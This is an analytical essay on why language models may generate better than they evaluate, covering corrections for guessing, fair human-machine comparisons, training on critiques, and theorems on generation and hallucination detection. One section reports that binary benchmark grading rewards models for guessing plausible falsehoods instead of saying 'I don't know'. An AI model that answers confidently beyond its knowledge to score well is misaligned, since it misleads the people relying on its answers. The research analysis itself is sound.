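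Guessing weakens the evidence from the two tasks that involved production. Hu and Frank measured the gap as a difference in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), without correcting for chance. Suppose a small model produces the right answer 2 per cent of the time and picks it from two options 50 per cent of the time, while a large model scores 60 and 80 per cent. The gap is 3.9 for the small model and 1.0 for the large one. Correcting the choosing scores for guessing gives 0 and 60 per cent, almost the same as the production scores, so neither model had any ability that the production task missed. The word-prediction result is stronger because it compares probabilities directly, and in the grammar task guessing helps equally in both formats.

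If the pattern holds, asking a small model for a verdict can understate what it knows and create an apparent reversal. Multiple-choice questions can hide a reversal by making the test of understanding easier than the test of production.

### Fair comparisons between people and models

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the linguists' distinction between competence and performance to machines that classify images. He illustrates the distinction with infants, who drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but stare longer at an object that floats in midair. Infants have some grasp of gravity, but their poor hand control hides it.

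He proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer. The first is to give machines human limits, for example by passing images through a model of the retina. The second is to give people machine limits. Some image classifiers label a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", which is less strange given that they can't answer "stripes". When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance.

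The third is to adapt the task to each kind of participant. In one study, people recognised objects in small image patches until the patches shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy dropped suddenly, while the machines' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers had chosen the patches using people's responses. When the patches were chosen using machines' responses, the machines' accuracy dropped just as suddenly. The same problem arises when wrong answers are selected because they fool a model, except that the selection then depends on the model's responses instead of people's. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, also warn that using people as the reference point can distort how results are interpreted.

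Some differences remain after such adjustments. Nine image networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, although people find this trivial and had the same two labels to choose from. Firestone considers this better evidence of a real difference, because neither the labels nor human limits can explain it.

Researchers can also favour people by assuming that they do well. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), people answering questions in Slovene about what a speaker meant scored about 85 per cent overall and as low as 67 per cent on one type of remark. This is a reason to measure people's scores instead of assuming, as West and colleagues did, that they are nearly perfect, although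 the study doesn't show how well people understand their own writing.

### Freedom of choice

A model can choose a verse form it has mastered when it writes a poem, but not when it judges one. Suppose a model knows the rules of 20 out of 100 verse forms and always applies them correctly. The table shows its percentage scores, corrected for guessing.

| | The model picks the form | Someone else picks the form |
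|---|---|---|
| Writing a poem in the form | 100 | 20 |
| Judging whether a poem follows the form | 100 | 20 |

The model writes and judges equally well in each column. But a study that let it choose which form to write in, then had it judge poems in all 100 forms, would compare 100 with 20.

An appendix to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* explains that the more right answers a question has, the easier it is to generate one. If one in ten possible answers is right, someone who guesses and checks needs ten tries on average. A judge, however, may have to deal with answers near the line between right and wrong. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but hard to tell whether any two given networks differ in structure. The paper calls this second task NP-hard, which nobody has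 proved, though no known method is fast for every pair. Having many right answers doesn't always make judging hard, since half of all whole numbers are odd and it is easy to check whether a number is odd.

This kind of gap is arguably an artefact. It arises because the two tests cover different verse forms, and it disappears when both cover the same ones. A person who knew 20 verse forms would show the same gap, so it isn't evidence of anything particular to language models.

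The opposing argument is that evaluation means judging whatever is submitted. An editor doesn't choose which manuscripts people send, and a model that reviews code can't limit its reviews to the kinds of program it understands. Knowing what to avoid is also part of writing well, so a test that assigns every topic leaves out a skill that writers normally use. Someone who makes the model a poetry judge because its own poems are flawless will get bad verdicts on 80 of the 100 forms, whatever the reason for the gap.

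The first argument is stronger for a claim about ability, because showing a reversal within a model requires testing writing and judging on the same items. The second matters for deciding whether to rely on a model as a judge. A study with that aim can let the model choose the form it writes in, but it should also report how well the model writes when someone else chooses the form. Otherwise readers may mistake a narrow writing range for a weakness in judging.

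Comparing models with people doesn't remove the problem, even if both choose what they write. If people attempt harder forms than the model does but get the same writing scores, they know more than the model and will judge better for that reason. Assigning some of the forms would reveal the difference in knowledge.

### Designing a fair test

No published study seems to combine all the controls needed to test for both a within-model reversal and a human-relative one. Such a study could work as follows.

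1. Before testing any model, collect questions whose answers a program or an expert can check. Assign every question, so that nobody chooses what to answer.
2. Have a separate group of people and models write answers. For each question, draw one right and one wrong answer at random from theirs, whether or not they fool anyone. Drop the questions for which the group produced only right or only wrong answers.
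3. Have each participant, human or model, answer a random half of the questions and judge the candidates for the other half. Answering a question first could help a person judge it, and seeing the candidates would give the answer away.
4. Allow the same time and tools for both tasks, and test models at several reasoning budgets.
5. Ask for a verdict and a degree of confidence on each candidate, and report separately how many right and how many wrong answers each judge accepts.

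Parts of this are already common practice. In *GAIN* (2026), people got the same instructions as the models, except for the response format, and had to pass attention checks. The experts in *TasteVal* all had the same computing budget, time budget and coding model. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people, unlike algorithms, get tired, so the order of the two tasks should also vary from person to person.

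To look for a human-relative reversal, researchers would compare the model with people who generate equally well. Choosing those people by their scores on a single set of questions would favor those who happened to do well on it, so researchers should use some questions to choose the people and others to compare them with the model. A within-model reversal would be convincing only if it appeared under more than one method of correcting for guessing and bias.

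*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should report about human baselines in tests of chemical and biological knowledge, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the uncertainty in their scores, and any differences between their test and the model's. The same details would help here, especially the uncertainty. Establishing a gap of two or three points between scores near 80 per cent would take several thousand questions.

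## Why training could make generation outrun evaluation

Some gaps between generating and evaluating may remain after correcting for guessing, bias and unequal effort, and training is the most likely cause. West and colleagues suggest the training objective, the kind of text that models learn from, and commercial pressure as possible causes, but they did not test them.

A base model learns by predicting text, so training rewards understanding only where it improves the predictions. A model has to do a sum, or something equivalent, to predict the result at the end of a worked sum. But few stories are followed by a question about how many designs the characters sketched, so a model can usually predict the text well without keeping count. If this training objective causes the gap between generation and evaluation, then changing the objective or training on text that contains more judgments should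 change the gap.

Training text comes from a great many authors. West and colleagues suggest that a model trained on it tends towards typical-looking output, favouring style and overall shape over the details that are needed to pass tests of understanding. The amount of text also matters, because a model can often reuse a solution where a person would have to work one out. An average person would need more than 32 years to read all of Wikipedia. This explanation predicts that models will write fluent text with wrong details, that generation will have a smaller lead on unfamiliar tasks, and that a model will judge better if the prompt describes one particular careful reader. It fits the mistakes models made in tracing programs, where they often gave the output of the usual program instead of the one they were shown.

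Commercial pressure may have led developers to favour methods that improve generation, because people find producing harder than judging and pay more for it. Similarly, West and colleagues point out that popular architectures work better for languages like English, which have received the most attention from researchers. If commercial pressure contributed to the gap, the gap should shrink as judging becomes valuable, for instance in automated code review. Reasoning models do judge proofs much better than GPT-4.1, but the other two explanations would also predict this if developers had changed the training. Commercial pressure could explain why developers chose certain methods, but not how those methods produce a gap.

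### Models trained to fill in missing text

Only Jiang and colleagues have directly compared training objectives. They first found that most models gain almost nothing by choosing among their own answers. Those models were autoregressive, meaning they had learned to predict the next token from the text before it. They then repeated the test on two Google models that had learned by filling in missing text. Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, was trained to supply only the stretches removed from a passage. Flan-UL2, with 20 billion, was trained on a mixture of such tasks.

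On average, choosing raised the two models' scores by 5.0 points on TriviaQA and 5.4 on TruthfulQA, both statistically significant gains. It raised them by 0.9 points on the mathematics problems and 0.05 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. The Flan models were weaker than many of the others, and a model that often gives both right and wrong answers to the same question can gain more from choosing. The next table therefore pairs each Flan model with the autoregressive model whose score for a random answer was closest.

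| Task | Model | Random answer | Chosen answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Flan-T5-XXL | 28.7 | 34.5 | +5.8 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-2 13B Chat | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | Flan-UL2 | 52.7 | 56.9 | +4.2 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-2 70B | 53.2 | 56.4 | +3.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Flan-T5-XXL | 20.1 | 26.1 | +6.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-3 | 26.3 | 26.1 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Flan-UL2 | 31.3 | 36.1 | +4.8 |
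| TruthfulQA | LLaMA-2 7B | 30.5 | 25.8 | −4.7 |

Flan-UL2's advantage on trivia nearly disappears in this comparison. Its advantage on TruthfulQA remains and doesn't depend on LLaMA-2 7B's poor result, since LLaMA-2 70B started at 28.9 and gained only 0.5.

The objective was not the only difference between the two groups of models:

- They trained on different text.
- The Flan models have a separate component that reads the whole prompt in both directions. This may help in comparing several answers, because the network can process the first answer in light of the last.
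- Google also trained the Flan models on a large collection of tasks with instructions, many of which ask for a choice or a label.

Jiang and colleagues expected that last kind of training to help the autoregressive models too, because choosing an answer resembles classification. But they found that instruction-tuned models were no better at choosing than base models. Instruction tuning is therefore a less likely explanation for the Flan results, though the mix of tasks may matter. Like the other models, the Flan models write their answers one token at a time, so they differ from the others less than the label "non-autoregressive" suggests.

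Jiang and colleagues advise against definitive conclusions. Properly testing the effect of the training objective would require two models with the same architecture, trained on the same text, that differ only in what they have to predict.

### Training on judgments

More recent experiments keep the autoregressive model and change what it is trained to do. Chen and colleagues found that small Qwen models judged solutions better after being trained only to judge them. They also measured how well these models then solved problems.

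To build the training data, the researchers had the model solve each problem eight times and used a program to mark the final answers. They discarded malformed or very long solutions, as well as problems the model got wrong every time. From the rest they took equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and rewarded the model for correctly judging which were right, never for solving a problem. The table gives average results over six collections of mathematics problems for models trained this way and for models rewarded only for correct answers to problems.

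| Size of model (parameters) | Problems solved after training to solve (%) | Problems solved after training to judge (%) | Tokens per solution after training to solve | Tokens per solution after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The averages hide some differences. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the largest model solved 18.1 per cent after training to solve and 11.7 per cent after training to judge. On the 2024 problems, it solved 16.3 per cent after training to solve and 19.4 per cent after training to judge.

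Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to better judgment, since a model that detects a mistake early does less unnecessary work. Another possibility is that rewarding correct answers encourages a model to write longer working, while rewarding correct verdicts does not.

They describe the transfer between the skills as one-sided, with learning to judge improving solving but not the reverse. This is plausible in mathematics because a model can judge a solution by solving the problem itself, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards correct solving, whereas a model can get every answer right without reading anyone else's solution. But the pattern didn't hold for the largest model, whose judging improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. There is less reason to expect any transfer for stories, because judging a story doesn't involve writing one.

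*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) gets a similar benefit without rewards. It trains models to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques of flawed answers instead of reproducing correct answers, which raised scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 4 to 10 per cent. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4o itself, since its critiques can contain explanations that the correct answers lack.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trained a model on critiques and then let it criticise and correct its answers to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The score rose from 23.3 per cent (7 problems) to 33.3 per cent (10 problems) when the model was trained on its own critiques, and to 40.0 per cent (12 problems) when it was trained on critiques by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The stronger teacher therefore led to a higher score, but the difference was only two problems.

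In both critique studies, the model learned to judge by predicting the next token in text full of judgments. The objective therefore can't fully explain poor judging. West and colleagues' explanation works better as a claim about both the objective and the training text, because ordinary text contains many more finished works than careful assessments of them.

The network's design doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares the computation needed to check a long logical deduction with the computation needed to find it. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can check the deduction within its fixed number of layers, while finding it belongs to a substantially harder class of problems. This supports the usual expectation that judging is easier than generating. It shows that a transformer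 could contain a good checker, but it doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces one.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a more specific pressure than the commercial one. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Since the dates differed each time, the model had no settled answer, and its probabilities presumably reflected this, but it answered anyway.

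"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the way developers test models rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who select models by such scores will favour those that guess.

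Their remedy is to state a confidence level *t* in the question and deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a level of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90 per cent.

This can explain why a model writes an answer that is doubtful by its own probabilities. In that case the model can evaluate the answer, but training has discouraged it from acting on its uncertainty. This explanation doesn't cover why a model misjudges an answer that someone else wrote.

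### Producing valid text without knowing what is valid

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) prove in *Language Generation in the Limit* that an algorithm can learn to produce valid text without ever identifying exactly which text is valid. They define a language as any set of strings, so a simple example can use numbers instead of sentences.

Suppose the valid numbers are either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown negative bound upwards, such as −5, −4, −3 and so on. An opponent chooses one of these sets and shows the learner valid numbers one at a time, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. The learner never sees a number marked as invalid, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right.

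Producing a new valid number is easy because every possible set contains all the positive numbers. The learner can name any positive number it hasn't seen yet.

Identifying the set is impossible in general. If the learner always guesses that the lowest number so far is the bound, it will eventually be right about any set that has a bound. But if every integer is valid, it will keep revising its guess forever. If it always guesses "all integers", it will be wrong about every set with a bound. No cleverer rule can work for all the sets, because the opponent can proceed as follows:

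1. Show −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses that the bound is −1. The learner must do this at some point. Otherwise the opponent could continue forever, −1 would really be the bound, and the learner would never have identified it.
2. Show −2, then continue upwards until the learner guesses that the bound is −2.
3. Do the same with −3, −4 and every lower number.

Every integer appears eventually, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner goes back to guessing a bound infinitely many times. It can never settle whether every very negative number is valid.

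This example simplifies one that Kleinberg and Mullainathan adapted from earlier work. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identification from valid examples is impossible in general, even for the languages that very simple machines called finite automata produce. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages allow it, and they are very limited. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every collection of infinite languages that one can arrange in a list.

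In harder cases than the integers, there may be no new string that belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) also explains why a learner that generates from the first fitting candidate on the list can fail. If a candidate listed before the target contains the whole target and some invalid strings, valid examples will never rule it out, so the learner will never move past it.

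Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead call a candidate *critical* if it fits all the examples so far and lies entirely inside every earlier candidate that also fits. At step *t*, their algorithm considers the first *t* candidates, takes the last critical one, and outputs a new string from it. This works for two reasons:

- The target eventually becomes critical and stays so. Any earlier candidate that lacks part of the target drops out once an example from that part appears, and the earlier candidates that remain all contain the target.
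- From then on, any critical candidate further down the list lies inside the target, so every string in it is valid.

The algorithm never finds out when it has reached this point.

Generation also has an advantage when the list is finite and identification is possible. Suppose that either all strings are valid or only those of even length. The learner can't be sure which is true after any number of even-length examples, so no fixed number of examples guarantees correct identification. But the learner can safely write new even-length strings from the start. For every finite list, some fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee correct generation.

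However, the theorem doesn't establish a within-model reversal. The learner in the integer example can perfectly judge positive numbers, which are the only numbers it writes. It avoids the negative numbers that it can't judge, like the model that writes poems only in the verse forms it has mastered. The theorem shows that a learner free to choose what it writes can generate valid examples in cases where it couldn't learn exactly what is valid, even with unlimited time and computing power.

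### Detecting errors with and without labelled mistakes

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) extends this framework to evaluation. Its detector is given valid examples and can check which strings a language model can output. It must decide whether all of those strings are valid.

They prove that this is possible for exactly those collections of languages that a learner can identify. If a learner can identify the target, the detector checks the model's outputs against it one by one until it finds an invalid one. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can identify the target by treating each candidate language as a model's output. Valid examples rule out candidates that lack them, the detector rules out candidates that contain invalid strings, and the learner picks the first candidate left.

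In the integer example, suppose the model under test can output any integer. It makes no errors if all integers are valid, and infinitely many errors if there is a bound. A detector given only valid numbers therefore can't determine whether the model makes errors.

Labelled mistakes solve this problem. Suppose the detector eventually sees every integer, each marked as valid or invalid. It assumes that the model makes no errors until it sees a number marked invalid that the model can output. If −5 is the bound, −6 will eventually appear with the label "invalid", and that will settle whether the model makes errors. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every collection of languages that one can list.

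Their impossibility result is about judging a model's entire set of possible outputs. A single number can be judged by a trivial rule that calls it invalid until it appears among the examples. This rule is eventually right about any number, because every valid number appears at some point. It is useless in practice because it rejects every valid statement that is new, but it shows that the theorem doesn't rule out good judgments of single answers, which most of the studies of language models measured.

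Karbasi and colleagues conclude that automated detection requires negative examples labelled by experts. That goes further than their theorem, because detection is possible without such examples for some collections of languages. Ordinary training text also contains many labelled mistakes, such as corrections, bug reports and bad reviews, though some of the labels are wrong. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible with unreliable labels, and how many labels it takes. The gains that Chen and colleagues got from training on marked solutions are consistent with the general idea that labelled mistakes help.

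### A lower limit on errors in generation

Kalai and colleagues prove a result that seems to point the other way. They turn a base model into a judge by accepting a text if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's error rate as a generator then can't be much less than twice its error rate as this kind of judge:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
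- err_iiv is the share of wrong verdicts in an "Is-It-Valid" test. Half of the test consists of texts from the training distribution, and half of errors picked at random, each with the same chance.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors among all plausible texts. The judge accepts a text if its probability is above 1 / |E|.
- δ compares the training text with the model's own output. It is the difference between the shares of each that lie above the threshold.

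The proof assumes that the number of plausible texts is finite and that the training text contains no errors. The inequality then holds for every base model, but it is informative only if |V| / |E| and δ are small. A version for answers to prompts replaces |V| / |E| with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

The argument is short:

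1. Every error that the judge accepts has a probability above 1 / |E|. The share of errors that it accepts is therefore no greater than the probability that the model writes one of them.
2. The share of training text that the judge rejects exceeds the share of the model's output that it would reject by at most δ. That rejected output consists of errors and valid texts. The valid texts have a total probability of at most |V| / |E|, because each has at most 1 / |E|.
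3. The two shares add up to 2 · err_iiv. The accepted and rejected errors together make up err. So 2 · err_iiv is at most err + |V| / |E| + δ, and rearranging gives the inequality.

A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the judge rejects every date because its probability is just below that. The judge is therefore wrong only about the true date, which makes err_iiv 50 per cent, and δ is zero. According to the inequality, the model must get at least 99.7 per cent of such birthdays wrong. It actually gets 364 out of 365 wrong, which is also 99.7 per cent.

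The pre-training objective gives us reason to expect a small δ. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor and rescaling the rest would improve its predictions. Once training has reached a minimum of prediction error, no such improvement is possible.

Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this rule that did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

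The inequality says nothing when valid texts are at least as numerous as errors, because |V| / |E| is then 1 or more. That may well be the case for a request to write a story. It is also the case for true-or-false questions, which have one right and one wrong answer. For multiple-choice questions with a single right answer among *C* options, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate limit:

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

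Here opt is the lowest error rate any model of the same kind could reach as a judge, with any threshold. For example, an old type of model that uses only the previous two words can't determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that settles this comes before those two words. It misjudges the two endings half the time, so with *C* = 2 it must also generate the wrong ending at least half the time.

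### How the results fit together

Rearranging the first inequality gives a limit on how far generation can get ahead of the judge built from the model's probabilities. If 10 per cent of a model's outputs are errors and the other two terms are negligible, the judge can be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner, however, can generate without errors and still be unable to identify which negative numbers are valid.

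The two results are compatible because that learner writes only a narrow part of what is valid. In a finite version of the integer example, 60 per cent of the training text could be positive numbers and 40 per cent valid negative numbers. A model writes only positive numbers and gives each a probability above the threshold. The judge built from it rejects all negative numbers, so it is wrong about 40 per cent of the valid half of the test, or 20 per cent of the whole. But all of the model's output lies above the threshold, compared with 60 per cent of the training text, so δ is 40 points. Twice 20 minus 40 is zero, so the inequality is consistent with a model that writes without errors.

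Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a tension between validity and breadth, where breadth is how much of the valid range a generator covers. Their algorithm may produce strings from an ever smaller part of the target language. They asked whether some loss of breadth is unavoidable, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) takes up that question. According to Karbasi and colleagues, later work has shown that generating with breadth is harder than generating valid strings, and in some cases as hard as identifying the language. A generator can therefore outperform the judge built from its probabilities if it can restrict its output to what it has learned, but much less so if it has to cover everything in its training text.

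The inequality also doesn't cover how a model answers when someone asks whether a text is valid. The judge in the proof is a researcher's calculation from the model's probabilities, and it requires knowing how many errors are possible. A model's answer in words can differ from that calculation, since the grammar experiments found only weak agreement between models' answers and their probabilities. A model could therefore write valid text 90 per cent of the time, have probabilities that separate valid texts from random errors at least 95 per cent of the time, and still answer "yes" for every text.

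The choice of wrong candidates limits the guarantee further. Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent probability to one wrong date for someone's birthday. It will usually write that date, and the judge built from its probabilities will accept it. This hardly affects the score in the Is-It-Valid test, because the date is only one of 364 wrong ones. But if the candidates are the model's own answers, that date will come up nine times out of ten. A judge can therefore do well on random errors and still bring only the small gains that Jiang and colleagues found.

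### How far the theory applies to trained models

The results about learning in the limit assume unlimited examples, unlimited computing power, and a learner that can check whether any given string belongs to any given candidate language. A language model has a fixed amount of training text and no list of candidate languages to check. The results show that learning to generate valid strings requires less information than learning exactly which strings are valid, but they don't predict how large the gap between generation and evaluation will be in any particular model.

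Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications favour the detector, so real detection should be even harder. This is convincing for the unlimited computing power and the error-free examples, but less so for the complete absence of labelled mistakes, since real training text contains some and developers add more after pre-training.

Kalai and colleagues' inequality doesn't depend on the architecture or on predicting one token at a time, so it applies more directly to real models. They expect errors in training text to make generation worse. But the inequality restricts base models much more than the chat models that most studies tested. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pre-training but less well after reinforcement learning. Such training can increase δ, and a model with a large δ can generate few errors even if its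 probabilities separate valid from invalid text poorly.

Researchers could test the theory by checking whether later training that makes a model write more narrowly improves its generation while the judge built from its probabilities stays the same or gets worse. They can estimate δ by comparing training text with the model's own output, but for most kinds of text they would have to guess the threshold. The Olmo 3 models would suit such a study because the Instruct and Think versions share a base model.
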